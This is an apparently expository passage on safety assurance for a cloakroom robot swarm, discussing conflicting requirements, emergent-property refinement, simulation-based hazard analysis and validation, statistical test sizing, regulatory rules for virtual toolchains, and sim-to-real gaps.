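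The same approach could be applied to the cloakroom, here with invented figures. The organisers will accept one serious injury from a blocked exit per million events. One event in 1,000 ends in an evacuation, and a blocked exit injures someone in one evacuation out of ten. The exit may then be blocked in at most one evacuation out of 100, because 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000. It is harder to find the share of stationary robots at which an exit is blocked 1% of the time, because that depends on where robots tend to stop, which depends on how they interact. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly had the same difficulty with the platelets, and concluded that there is no simple mapping from accident rates for the whole system to failure rates for its parts.

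### When two limits conflict

Even well-chosen limits may be impossible to meet together. Suppose that 100 robots are working at the end of a concert and a crowd fills the passage to the delivery site for five minutes. Thirty robots carrying jackets need to get through. Requirement 4.3 allows the whole swarm to come within two metres of a person at most nine times in 1,000 seconds, so at most nine robots can pass. Requirement 2.1 allows at most nine more to stand and wait. The other 12 must keep moving elsewhere, and if they have no room to turn back, the swarm must break one of the limits. Requirement 2.2 also requires the waiting robots to move after 100 seconds.

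Deploying fewer robots would not help the designers. In a swarm of ten, one stationary robot is already 10%, so no robot could ever stand still outside the delivery site for more than ten seconds. The designers could instead have the waiting robots move a few centimetres every nine seconds. No robot would then count as stationary, and the swarm would meet all three requirements while obstructing the passage as much as before.

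The robots also cannot easily share out the nine permitted approaches. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly distinguish hazards that one unit can detect from hazards that exist only among many units. A single artificial platelet could be built to detect that it is in the wrong tissue, but detecting that a clot has grown too large requires information about many platelets. The cloakroom limits divide in the same way. A robot can measure its own speed near a guest and the time since it last moved, but it cannot count how many other robots have passed close to someone in the last quarter of an hour, because it receives data only from robots within five metres. The designers would have to give every robot a cautious rule that keeps the total low, which would make the robots wait more.

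Requirement 4.3 may even conflict with the swarm's purpose. Unlike 2.1, it has no exception for the delivery site. If a robot has to come within two metres of a guest to hand over a jacket, returning 50 jackets would take well over an hour, and returning 10,000 would take almost 13 days. Perhaps the team intended handovers to happen at a counter, or did not mean to count handovers, but the requirement would need to specify this.

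The argument pattern does not expose such conflicts, because each requirement has its own verification argument. One engineer could test the limit on encounters using robots that wait for the crowd to clear, while another uses an empty hall to test the limits on standing still. All the tests could pass, even if both engineers use the same 100 robots and the same algorithm.

A team could close this gap by adding a claim that the swarm can meet all 28 requirements at once in every permitted condition. To support it, engineers would record all the metrics together in each run, including runs with a crowd in the passage. The team would also have to decide which limit to relax when no behaviour satisfies them all. Waiting is probably safer beside a crowd at the end of a concert, but not in front of an exit during a fire.

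### Whether emergent properties can be refined

The pattern's strategy S2.1 replaces the allocated safety requirements with a measurable list, which AMLAS calls refinement. In the stricter computer science sense, a developer refines an abstract specification by replacing it with a more concrete one and proving that the functional properties still hold. For example, a specification might refer to the *set* of guests who have left jackets, while the program stores their names in a list. A "retrieve relation" maps each list to the set it represents by ignoring order and repetition. The developer then proves that adding a name to the list always has the same effect as adding a guest to the set.

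Polack and Stepney (2005), in *Emergent Properties Do Not Refine*, argue that this kind of development does not work for emergent behaviour. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. A small pattern called a "glider" reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps.

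Suppose a customer wants a system in which gliders cross a region and two gliders that meet become one. These requirements describe movement and collision, but the program is written in terms of cells, states and neighbours, and no cell ever moves. No operation in the program corresponds to "move the glider", so a simple retrieve relation cannot link the requirement to the code. The cell rule does not guarantee a glider, because gliders appear only from certain starting arrangements. Polack and Stepney also cite work in which the same rule produced mostly different behaviour on an irregular tiling.

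How much this argument weakens the safety requirements pattern depends on which translation it is applied to. In AERoS, engineers first translate the allocated requirements into measurable ones, for example from "keep exits and passages clear" to "fewer than 10% of robots stationary". Both statements describe a group of robots in a room, but the second omits where the stationary robots are, which a better metric could fix.

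The language changes later, when designers turn limits on the group into rules for one robot. A rule such as "stop if there is an obstacle ahead" does not mention a passage, a queue or a percentage, so the objection applies in full here. But the pattern includes no claim that anyone derived the robot's rules from the group's requirements. It requires evidence that the resulting swarm meets those requirements, which may come from tests. AERoS therefore mostly avoids the step that Polack and Stepney rule out, and so relies on verification for assurance that a proof would have supplied.

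The exceptions are the entries in the measurable list that already concern single robots. Requirement 2.2, for example, obliges every robot to move at least once every 100 seconds. It uses a rule about individual robots to guard against blocked paths in the room, but robots in a queue could obey it by edging forward and back while the path stays blocked. Its justification would have to include evidence about groups of robots, since a proof about one robot that obeys the rule would not help.

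Polack and Stepney call their work a position paper, base it on one of the simplest emergent systems, and leave out the probabilistic methods and structured arguments that they expect engineers to need. They also concede that ordinary refinement involves a good deal of trial and error, although textbooks present it otherwise. Engineers can accept their argument as a reason not to expect a proof and still attempt a safety case.

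A year later, Stepney, Polack and Turner offered a partial solution in *Engineering Emergence* (2006). They reject the idea that emergent behaviour is by definition surprising, and think engineers can design for it in a principled way. They propose three models: one of the whole system, one of the individual part, and one that combines the parts so that the wanted behaviour emerges. An "integration environment" links the models by giving engineers a common frame of reference for the system and its parts. This environment is the grid for gliders and the blood vessel for artificial platelets.

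For the cloakroom, it could be the floor plan, with the position of every robot over time. A robot's rules determine how its position changes, and whether an exit is blocked also depends on the robots' positions. Engineers could then write a requirement such as "a clear route at least one metre wide must lead to every exit, with no interruption longer than ten seconds" (an invented example). This would be better than limiting the percentage of stationary robots, because it describes the hazard itself. It also follows Polack and Stepney's earlier advice to establish how to detect the emergent property. Engineers would still have to find rules that keep the route clear. Stepney and colleagues accept that this takes a creative design step, and say that much remains to be done.

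Another reply is that engineers can validate the translation by simulation instead of deriving it. A single realistic run in which nine robots obey every limit and still block an exit would refute the claim that the limits are sufficient. A thousand runs without a blocked exit would support the claim only for conditions like those simulated. Stepney and colleagues also warn that assurance about a simulation does not transfer to the physical system, whose behaviour also depends on the physics of the machines and their surroundings.

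York's more recent *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole autonomous system, whereas AMLAS covers one learned component. SACE first appeared in 2022 and was revised in July 2026. Engineers using it write safety requirements at several tiers, from the whole system down to its parts. The requirements at each tier must be traceable to those above and preserve their intent.

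Under the SACE pattern, an engineer must support every requirement in at least one of two ways. She can show with evidence at the current tier that the system satisfies the requirement, or she can show that the design at the next tier down addresses it. A separate goal covers hazardous failures that the design at that tier might introduce. This choice of support helps with emergent behaviour because an engineer could keep "exits stay clear" as a requirement on the whole swarm and support it with evidence about the whole swarm, without dividing it among the robots.

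But lower tiers must preserve the intent of higher ones, so Polack and Stepney's problem returns wherever the engineer does divide a requirement. SACE gives no method for checking that a rule for one robot preserves the intent of a limit on all fifty. It also focuses on individual autonomous systems, and states that it does not explicitly consider the additional implications of several systems working together. A team could treat the swarm as a single system and its robots as parts, but that would extend the guidance beyond its stated scope.

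### Hazards that nobody has listed

All these methods start from a hazard someone has already thought of. The insulin pump's hazard log, for example, omitted allergy. Rae and Alexander (2011) note in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?* that no deterministic method exists for finding a system's hazards. SACE therefore places an assurance claim point on the list of hazards, so that engineers must argue separately that the list is sufficient.

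The artificial platelets show how easily a hazard list can be incomplete. Two safety engineers and a doctor brainstormed eight accidents that the platelets might cause and seven hazards that might lead to them. One of the accidents is clotting throughout the body, which is usually fatal. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly point out that none of their seven hazards leads to it. Their hazard table also links no hazard to an allergic reaction, another accident on their list. They present the list as a starting point and recommend consulting more specialists. They also warn that hard work on hazard analysis does not by itself justify a claim of completeness. If a system is too complicated or too unfamiliar for anyone to make that claim convincingly, its developers may have to change the design.

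Simulation can help by producing accidents that people did not foresee. Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, tried this on a military system of systems, a set of separate, partly autonomous systems that operate together. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft mistakes a civilian car for a tank. Whether anyone attacks the car depends on the other units, their procedures and the timing, so studying the aircraft alone won't reveal the danger. An accident may also happen when every unit behaves normally.

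Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly describe the method in more detail. Engineers build a simulation in which each unit is a separate agent, and choose the accidents they are worried about, such as collisions between aircraft. They then apply five guide words to six aspects of a generic agent to list deviations, or ways an agent might depart from its intended behaviour. A program runs the simulation with different combinations of deviations and records which accidents occur.

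The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, because 20 deviations that can each be present or absent give more than a million. The engineers therefore estimate how likely each deviation is, and the program skips combinations less likely than one in ten million per year of operation, a cut-off borrowed from the nuclear industry. For example, if every deviation had a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in a run and the cut-off were one in ten million per run, the program would simulate every pair of deviations (one in a million) but no group of three (one in a billion). Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the deviations are independent. In the cloakroom, one spilled drink could disable three robots, and a search that treated their faults as independent would skip that case.

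A decision-tree algorithm then looks for rules that connect deviations with accidents, such as "aircraft 1 collides with aircraft 2 if aircraft 1 has lost radio communication". These rules give only a broad explanation, so another tool traces the record of a run back from the accident to the events that led to it. If the engineers judge the sequence plausible, they change the design or the operating procedures.

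Alexander and Kelly tried the method on two case studies, one hypothetical and one supplied by industry. They report that it found some interesting hazards and call the results promising, but say the work needs repeating in a real development project. The simulation can be inaccurate in some respects and still be useful for finding hazards, as long as it reveals at least one real hazard that other methods missed. Several of its other accidents may turn out to be impossible, and engineers will have to spend time investigating them.

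Using the same runs to show that no hazards remain would be much harder. The search may miss accidents that the simulation could have produced, and the simulation may lack hazards that exist in reality. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly also worry that engineers may take a detailed and attractive animation without accidents as evidence that there are none to find. A neat explanation from the tracing tool could also stop them from looking for a different cause.

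The search also depends on which outcomes the program can recognise as accidents, so it is better at finding new causes of known accidents than new kinds of accident. In a cloakroom version, the deviations might include dead motors, lost radio links and dirty cameras, and the outcomes might include collisions and blocked exits. The program could find that a single dead motor blocks an exit when more than 40 robots are working, which people might not have guessed. It could not find that slow robots were causing guests to crush each other at the delivery point unless somebody had put moving guests into the simulation and made crushing one of the outcomes.

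Later research examines the assumptions behind the model. In *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, Ireland, Innes and colleagues (2023) look for accidents that could follow from false assumptions about where and how people will use a system. They combine formal modelling and simulation with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding causes of accidents. Their example is a car's door locks, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. For a swarm, the assumptions to challenge would include the one in requirement 3.5 that every person in the room carries a locating device.

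## Evidence from simulation

Releasing fifty untested robots into a crowd to see whether the limits are right would be irresponsible, so engineers use simulation. In the requirements pattern, simulation can support the validity claim (the limits are right) or the satisfaction claim (the swarm meets them), but a run designed for one may provide little evidence for the other.

### Testing the limits and testing the swarm

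The satisfaction claim is about one design, while the validity claim covers every design that would meet the limits, including those nobody has built. If engineers simulate a swarm that obeys the limits and no guest is harmed, the result is evidence about that swarm, but another swarm could obey the same limits and still block an exit.

A validation experiment should therefore look for the worst behaviour that the limits allow. Engineers can do this before the algorithm is finished. They can place nine of 100 robots in a doorway by hand, make them shuffle a few centimetres every 90 seconds to satisfy requirement 2.2, start an evacuation and time how long the simulated guests take to leave. If the robots trap people, the limits have failed, whatever the final design. Harmless runs are weaker evidence that the limits work, and their strength depends on how hard the engineers tried to cause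 harm.

A team that only needs its own design to be safe could simulate that design and watch for blocked exits directly. This would be reasonable evidence, but the argument would no longer rely on the limits, and the team would have to repeat the simulation every time it changed the robots' rules.

Engineers often use one simulator for both claims, so its mistakes affect both. If the simulated wheels grip the floor better than real ones, the robots will stop in time in every experiment. The safety case would show two pieces of evidence on separate branches, but a single wrong friction value could undermine both.

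### What the AERoS team simulated

Abeywickrama and colleagues write that they used Gazebo, a 3D robot simulator, to validate all the requirements except 3.5, which concerns locating devices. The virtual room was an exact replica of the 4-metre by 4-metre laboratory that the team uses for its physical robots.

The paper reports little else about the simulation. It does not give the number or length of the runs, the number of robots, the rules they followed or the outcome. It is also unclear how many requirements were validated, because the caption for a picture of the simulation mentions "several" while the text claims all but one. Nor does the paper explain what validating a requirement in Gazebo involved. The simulation may have tested whether a swarm that obeyed the requirements could still cause harm, or it may have tested whether robots could stay within the limits, which would show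 only that the limits are attainable.

It is unclear how some requirements could have been simulated. Under Requirement 3.3, the swarm must work in a dry environment, but a simulated room is dry by default. Under Requirement 4.5, one trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots, so a meaningful test would need a model of human attention or a real person at a screen. The swarm must also work on slopes of up to 20 degrees, but an accurate simulation of a room with a level floor has no slopes.

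Leaving out requirement 3.5 may also affect the requirements that the team did simulate. A robot has to know where people are before it can slow down for them. A simulator stores everyone's exact position, which a programmer can pass directly to the robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues do not state how their simulated robots located people. If they used the stored positions, no run would have included a guest whose device had a flat battery.

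Copying the laboratory lets engineers run the same experiment in the real and the virtual room, so any difference they find cannot come from the floor plan. But the safety claim concerns events with 50 to 10,000 attendees. The AERoS process requires a team to specify how closely the test environment must match the place of use. Its creators also accept that testing will leave a gap, and ask engineers to keep an "erroneous behaviour log" of the differences they expect in deployment.

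### What a four-metre room cannot test

Room size matters more than it may seem. The figures below are calculated from the published limits and are not the AERoS team's results.

Suppose an attendee stands at the centre of the room. Each corner is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 metres away. Requirement 4.2 obliges robots to stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of an attendee, so every robot is always inside the slow zone. The runs could show that robots can drive slowly, but no robot would have to brake from full speed at the edge of the zone, which is when a late detection or a long stopping distance would cause trouble. If the attendee moved about 17 centimetres towards one corner, the opposite corner would start to fall outside the zone, and if the attendee stood in a corner, 56% of the floor would be outside it. The result therefore depends on where people stood, which Abeywickrama and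 colleagues do not report.

The slow zone also makes the collision limit trivial to meet. A collision counts as high-impact above 0.5 metres per second. With a guest at the centre, robots that keep to the zone's speed limit each travel below 0.25 metres per second, so even a head-on collision happens at less than 0.5. Requirement 1.1 therefore holds however badly the robots avoid one another. Engineers could remove the guest and let the robots drive faster, but they would then be testing collisions in a room without people. In a real hall, robots would speed up in the empty parts and slow down near guests, and a fast robot might run into the back of one that had just braked.

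The small room is too harsh a test of another requirement, 4.3, which limits how often robots come within two metres of a person. A circle with a two-metre radius around a guest at the centre touches all four walls, leaving only the corners outside, so a robot going from one corner to another has to enter it. Ten such trips in 1,000 seconds would break the limit, although the same robot could have gone round the guest in a larger hall.

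The size of the room also affects communication. Robots in the cloakroom can exchange data only within 5 metres, and the room's diagonal is 5.66 metres. If the robots stood at random positions, fewer than one pair in 1,000 would be out of range. Four of the requirements limit the damage when 10% of the robots lose all communication. In the cloakroom, such a fault isolates only the robots that have it. In a hall 40 metres long, a faulty robot might have been the only link between two groups, so its failure could separate them.

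Engineers cannot solve this by matching the density of a real event. Twenty robots in the laboratory have as much space each as 500 robots in a 400-square-metre hall, but a 20-metre queue does not fit in the laboratory.

Gazebo can simulate a larger room with little more than extra computing time, and requirement 6.3 in AERoS calls for simulations in multiple environments representative of real use. But the larger room would have no physical counterpart in the laboratory, so the team would lose the direct comparison that made the replica attractive.

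### How much simulated time a limit needs

Under Requirement 6.2, engineers must repeat all simulations "a sufficient number of times" for the results to represent typical use, but Abeywickrama and colleagues do not suggest a number. The table gives the amount of simulation needed to support each of four claims with 95% confidence. The calculations assume that collisions and encounters occur independently at a constant average rate, so their counts follow a Poisson distribution. For the two claims that compare faulty with fault-free operation, the amounts give an 80% chance of supporting the claim if the faults make no difference.

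| Claim | Simulated time needed |
|---|---|
| The average is below one high-impact collision a day (1.1, read as an average) | 3 days without a collision |
| The chance of a high-impact collision on any given day is below 1% (close to 1.1 read literally) | 299 days without a collision |
| Motor faults cause less than 10% more encounters with people (4.9), starting from 9 in 1,000 seconds | About 38 hours with the faults and 38 without |
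| Communication faults cause less than 0.1% more high-impact collisions (1.2), starting from one a day | About 12.4 million days with the faults and 12.4 million without |

The first two rows use the same reasoning. If collisions average λ a day, the chance of seeing none in n days is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n, so n collision-free days give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the daily rate. Three collision-free days are therefore just enough to support an average below one. If "fewer than one collision" means none at all, no number of collision-free days can prove it, and engineers can only show that a collision is unlikely. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a collision on any given day is below 1% takes 299 collision-free days, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is slightly less than 0.05. A safety case could describe either experiment as "no collisions in simulation,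 with 95% confidence", and a reader would need the number of days to know which claim it supported.

For the comparisons, each set of runs needs a time of about 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (r × d²), where r is the fault-free rate and d is the relative increase that the engineers want to rule out. The values 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 95% confidence and the 80% chance of success. Because d is squared, ruling out an increase of 0.1% takes 10,000 times as many collisions as ruling out one of 10%. The 12.4 million days in the last row are about 34,000 years, so a simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time would need about 34 years for each set of runs.

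A safer swarm would need even more simulation. If the robots had one high-impact collision every 100 days instead of every day, engineers would need 1.2 billion simulated days in each set, because they would still have to observe the same number of collisions. As written, requirement 1.2 is practically impossible to verify by counting collisions. The team could relax it to rule out only increases large enough to matter, or look for a different kind of evidence, such as showing that robots avoid each other using only their own sensors, so that losing the radio link has no direct effect on collisions. It would still have to consider indirect effects, such as more robots taking the same route.

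Engineers can save some time by starting each faulty run from the same arrangement of robots and guests as a fault-free run, so that chance affects both alike. This helps more the longer the paired runs stay similar. In a swarm, if one robot turns differently, the path of every other robot may soon change.

The independence assumption probably makes the figures too optimistic. A jam might cause a dozen collisions in a minute and then none for weeks, and a collision rate takes longer to estimate when counts vary this much. The 299 days must also differ from one another, because a deterministic simulation that always starts from the same arrangement repeats the same day.

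Requirement 8.2 creates a smaller problem by having engineers repeat simulations equally often in every test environment. This prevents a team from running mostly easy cases, but an equal mix does not reflect typical use. Suppose a venue hosts nine quiet exhibitions for every sold-out concert, and all its collisions happen at concerts. Engineers who simulated both equally often would overestimate the average collision rate fivefold. They could correct the average by weighting the runs, but reporting each environment separately would be more useful, because safe exhibitions do not reduce the risk to concert guests.

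### Why the simulator needs its own argument

Running more simulations gives a better estimate of how the simulated swarm behaves, but it is not evidence that the simulated swarm resembles the real one.

Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly could tolerate errors in a simulation that they used only to find hazards, but they warn that simulation used to support a safety argument directly "must aim higher", particularly in gaining confidence in the results. Simulation has a limited role in their sketch of a safety case for artificial platelets, where the claim that the platelets will not damage a membrane in the kidney also rests on theory, animal tests and clinical trials. Engineers have no accepted method for combining these kinds of evidence, so readers have to judge for themselves how strongly they support the claim together.

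They also narrow the task. Engineers need evidence that they can predict the properties in the safety requirements, not an accurate model of the whole system, and they can exclude conditions in which they cannot predict those properties. To support requirement 2.1, a cloakroom simulator has to reproduce when robots stop and for how long, but not the weave of the jackets. Somebody may still have to argue that an omitted detail is irrelevant, because heavy winter coats, for example, might slow a robot down. Engineers also need to model the surroundings, which means the patient's immune system for the platelets and the crowd for the cloakroom. The crowd could easily be harder to model than the robots.

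Ghetiu, Polack and Bown, in *Argument-driven Validation of Computer Simulations*, propose setting out such reasoning in GSN. In their example pattern, the top claim is that the simulation results are valid. Three contexts define the purpose of the research, its requirements and the meaning of "valid". Three smaller claims cover the scientific model, the software that implements it and the setup of the experiment.

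The cloakroom simulation's model, software and test scenarios could each be faulty independently of the others. The model might contain guests who never step backwards. The software might use the wrong time unit when it checks for stationary robots. The engineers might run the simulation only with one guest at the centre of a four-metre room. Checking the code line by line would not reveal the first or third fault.

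Ghetiu, Polack and Bown want researchers to build the argument before and during the modelling instead of adding it at the end. They say an argument can prove only that a simulation complies with stated requirements, not that it is valid, and that the judgement remains subjective and tied to a context. They also report that large GSN arguments are hard to maintain, and that a critical goal looks just like a trivial one because the notation has no formal way to express uncertainty. Unlike goals, assumptions and justifications cannot be broken down into parts.

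This last problem affects the safety requirements pattern. Engineers justify their validation method in J2.2, a justification node, but the case for using a simulator is too long to fit in one node. A team could keep J2.2 as a summary and attach the full argument about the simulator at an assurance claim point on the link to the validation results.

### Showing that two systems behave alike

*Equivalence Arguments for Complex Systems Simulations*, by Ghetiu, Alexander and colleagues, gives a more detailed example. An established C++ simulation of competing plants could not handle populations of millions, so they rewrote it in a language suited to parallel computing. They had to convince an ecologist that the new version was "adequately equivalent" to the old, meaning that the two would produce the same results over the whole range of conditions that concerned them.

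They divided the claim into three: the programs represent the same science, they implement it in equivalent ways, and they give the same results. For the first, they had to write down assumptions that nobody had listed before, such as that the landscape can be treated as flat and that a seed landing on an occupied spot usually fails to germinate. For the third, they could compare results only on populations small enough for the old program, whose size limit had prompted the rewrite. For larger populations, they relied on theoretical arguments and accepted lower confidence.

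A swarm team has the same difficulty when it compares its simulator with robots in a laboratory and then makes a claim about a hall. Emergent behaviour makes this worse, because a blockage may appear only above a certain number of robots. A match between the simulator and ten real robots would then be weak evidence that the simulator is accurate for 200.

A program that processes plants one after another could favour those at the start of its list, so the C++ version of the plant software collected every plant's demand for resources before sharing them out. A swarm simulator that updated its robots in a fixed order might have a similar bias. If two robots met at a doorway, the one earlier in the list would always go first, and the simulation would never show that two real robots might wait for each other indefinitely.

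Ghetiu, Alexander and colleagues run each program many times and use a standard statistical test to decide whether the two sets of results could come from the same distribution. But finding no difference is weak evidence of equivalence if there are few runs, and a careless team could pass most easily by testing very little. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, for example one percentage point in the share of stationary robots, and then collect enough runs to rule out anything larger.

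*Using argument notation to engineer biological simulations with increased confidence* (Alden, Andrews and colleagues, 2015) applies similar arguments to a simulation of cells forming lymphoid tissue in unborn mice. Where the researchers lacked evidence for a biological detail, they recorded the assumption they made instead, so that others could challenge it or design an experiment to test it. They acknowledge that a detailed rationale might instead make readers less willing to question the results.

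### Patterns for each part of a simulation study

*Potential and Challenges of Assurance Cases for Simulation Validation* (Wilsdorf, Zschaler and colleagues, 2024) defines the most complete set of patterns. The 13 patterns cover a study from its research question to its experiments. Their "requirements" apply to the simulation, such as that it must reproduce a set of measurements. In the cloakroom, one requirement might be that simulated robots must take as long to stop as real ones.

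For each such requirement on a simulation's behaviour, a team argues that it is relevant to the research question and that somebody can assess whether the simulation meets it. In a further pattern, the team argues that a simulation that met the whole set of requirements would be a suitable basis for answering the question. The stopping-time requirement would be relevant and assessable, but a set containing only that requirement would not be enough, because it would include nothing about guests.

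Two patterns concern the model. One supports the claim that the software correctly implements the intended model, and the other supports the claim that the model meets its behavioural requirements. Two more concern the experiments: the design must suit its purpose, and the engineers must carry it out correctly. Wilsdorf and colleagues place the number of repetitions under correct execution, so a swarm team would have to justify three days or 299 in that part of the argument.

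A study of how cells draw in a surface receptor called LRP6, part of a signalling pathway involved in development and cancer, illustrates the patterns. Biologists disagreed about which of two mechanisms moves the receptor into the cell. The simulation's only behavioural requirement was to match measurements of the receptor on the cell surface over time. Three independent publications supported this requirement. The modellers tried many settings and kept a configuration that reproduced the measurements.

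That fit alone is not strong evidence, because a search through enough settings may find one that fits for the wrong reasons. The modellers therefore also compared the simulation with measurements from a different experiment, which they had not used to build or adjust it, and the simulation reproduced those too. A cloakroom team could do the same by adjusting wheel friction until simulated runs matched ten laboratory runs, then checking whether the simulation predicted an eleventh run with twice as many robots.

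Wilsdorf and colleagues support the claim of correct execution by arguing that the modellers ran enough repetitions for 95% confidence. That confidence level is of little use unless the reader also knows how wide the resulting interval was.

Wilsdorf and colleagues acknowledge that writing the arguments takes considerable extra effort. They also note that GSN arguments are hierarchical, which suits one model or one experiment but does not show well how the parts of a study depend on each other. The arguments are also static, so they present the final model without the history of how it changed. This could matter a good deal for a safety case, because a reviewer would want to know if the engineers had discarded five versions of the crowd in which guests got hurt.

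The case study applies the patterns to a study published four years earlier. Two of that study's authors also helped write the patterns. The case study demonstrates that people who know a simulation well can fill in the patterns, but it doesn't test whether the patterns would help an outsider catch a bad simulation.

### How regulators judge simulation evidence

The AERoS paper contains no equivalent rules for cloakroom swarms, but vehicle regulators already assess simulators as well as their results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. In its preamble, the European Commission explains that authorities need criteria for judging manufacturers' validation results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains", the manufacturers' simulation software.

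In Part 4 of Annex III to the regulation, the European Commission sets out principles for assessing the credibility of a virtual toolchain, the components of the assessment and the documents each component requires. The regulation is still in force, and its current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The latest amendment, which the European Commission (2026) signed on 3 March, includes changes to a diagram of distances at crossings and to the rules on manufacturers' safety management.

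The UN regulation on driverless vehicles adopted in June 2026, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs, takes a similar approach. It requires manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs also lists a June 2026 proposal, for a parallel set of global rules, that manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A cloakroom team that followed this proposal would have to record that no two points in its virtual room are more than 5.66 metres apart. A reviewer could then work out that the runs had barely tested the limit on communication range.

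Regulators have not settled how credible a simulator must be before it can replace a physical test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the open issues in talks about allowing virtual tests as an alternative in other vehicle regulations include levels of credibility, the treatment of uncertainty and safety margins. A swarm team that borrowed the vehicle rules would have a sensible list of documents to prepare, but would have to set its own standard for how closely the simulation must match reality.

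### Measured gaps between simulated and real groups

Running identical code on simulated and real robots does not guarantee the same group behaviour. *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics* (2026) points out that a behaviour's code may carry over to hardware while its timing, its spatial arrangement or the way the robots interact changes.

*Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) used simulation to map which settings lead to which group behaviour. The researchers measured the top speed and turning rate of small wheeled robots, chose settings from the map that suited those limits, and tested them on the robots. The robots reproduced the predicted behaviours at a high rate. But milling, in which a group circles a common centre, was stable over a narrower range of settings on the robots than in simulation. A setting near the edge of the simulated range could therefore fail on real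 robots.

Learned controllers can go wrong in more surprising ways. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) reports tests, in simulation and then on TurtleBot 4 robots, of controllers that had learned from demonstrations. Most produced recognisable versions of the intended behaviour, but one that was supposed to spread the robots out made them gather instead, which can block exits in a cloakroom. The gap between simulated and real performance varied between tasks, and in a task about controlling speed the real robots did better than the simulated ones. The researchers suspect that much of the difference comes from a protective layer in the robots' hardware that the simulator lacked. A better result than predicted is still a warning for a safety case, because something missing from the simulator affects how the robots behave and could make them perform worse in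 another task.

Neither of these studies includes people. The nearest parallel to robots among guests may be *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026), in which a single robotic fish interacted with live fish. The researchers trained the robot's controllers in simulation with different models of fish behaviour, then compared the number of goals per trial in simulation and in the tank. They measured the gap as a Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of results must shift to match the other. With the best fish model, the gap was 7.8 goals (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 11.0). Chance variation between trials does not explain a gap this large, because it was at most 1.22 goals when controllers were tested in simulation against the same fish model used to train them. The fish models were inaccurate, and a model of a crowd could be inaccurate in the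 same way.

The real results were also consistently more spread out than the simulated ones. This makes it harder to verify a worst-case limit in simulation, such as fewer than 20 approaches to people in 1,000 seconds of faulty operation. A simulator could predict the average number of approaches correctly but greatly underestimate how often the worst runs occur.

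## Combining simulation with formal models and robot trials

Engineers can't tell from a simulator's results alone where it departs from reality, so they need something to compare it with. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, by Abeywickrama and seven colleagues, compares four versions of the same cloakroom: a formal model, a simple simulation, a detailed simulation and real robots. It first appeared in 2024, and an IEEE conference published it in May 2025.

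### One cloakroom at four levels

Five robots have 200 seconds to find three carriers (platforms for jackets) in an arena 3.7 metres square and take them to a zone along the right-hand wall. The robots wander at random until they find a carrier. A red zone measuring 85 by 185 centimetres surrounds a fire exit in the bottom left corner, and a 50-centimetre amber margin surrounds the red zone.

They checked two requirements. The first, which is not among the 28 in the AERoS paper, is that no robot may ever enter the red zone and no more than one may be in the amber zone. The second, requirement 2.1, is that no robot in a swarm of five may stand still outside the delivery site for more than ten seconds.

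The low-fidelity simulation is a C++ program in which robots recognise every object correctly and carriers vanish once delivered. The researchers ran it 1,000 times. They ran the high-fidelity simulation, built in Gazebo, only ten times. It includes friction, collisions and sensor noise, and its control code runs unchanged on the real robots. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots, which they tracked with external cameras so that faults in the robots' own sensors could not distort the measurements.

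| Average time in a 200-second trial | High-fidelity simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

In the low-fidelity data, a robot was in the red zone for 14 of 200 time steps, or about 14 seconds. The time spent blocking the exit therefore rose with each increase in realism, from 14 seconds to 46 to 73.

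Both the simulated and the real robots violated the fire exit requirement. Five trials are enough to show this, because a single entry refutes the claim that no robot enters the red zone at any time. They are too few to explain the differences in the table. The researchers had expected some variation, since the robots move randomly and small inaccuracies in a simulation accumulate. They suggest that the gap might shrink with many more trials, which would be impractical to run. The gap might also stay the same, and readers cannot judge because the paper gives averages without their spread. If the requirement had allowed a hypothetical average of 60 seconds in the red zone, the simulated swarm would have passed and the real one would have failed.

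The cameras also couldn't track robots underneath carriers. Ignoring gaps of less than a second, the position data covered 79% to 90% of each trial, and the longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds. The researchers used the nearest available reading for each second, so a robot could have crossed the red zone during a gap without adding to the count.

Requirement 2.1 received much less scrutiny. The study reports a violation only in the low-fidelity simulation, and the physical trials covered only the fire exit.

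### How a model checker works out the chance of standing still

A model checker is a program that checks a precisely stated property against every path through a mathematical model of a system. A simulation samples only some paths. The cloakroom researchers used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which also calculates how likely the paths are.

In a small example with invented numbers, a moving robot has a 2% chance of stopping each second, and a stopped robot has a 20% chance of moving off. These probabilities depend only on the model's current state, so an engineer studying stops of more than ten seconds has to add a state for each second of waiting.

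| State now | State one second later |
|---|---|
| Moving | Moving (98%) or Waiting 1 (2%) |
| Waiting 1 to Waiting 9 | The next waiting state (80%) or Moving (20%) |
| Waiting 10 | Stationary (80%) or Moving (20%) |
| Stationary | Stationary (80%) or Moving (20%) |

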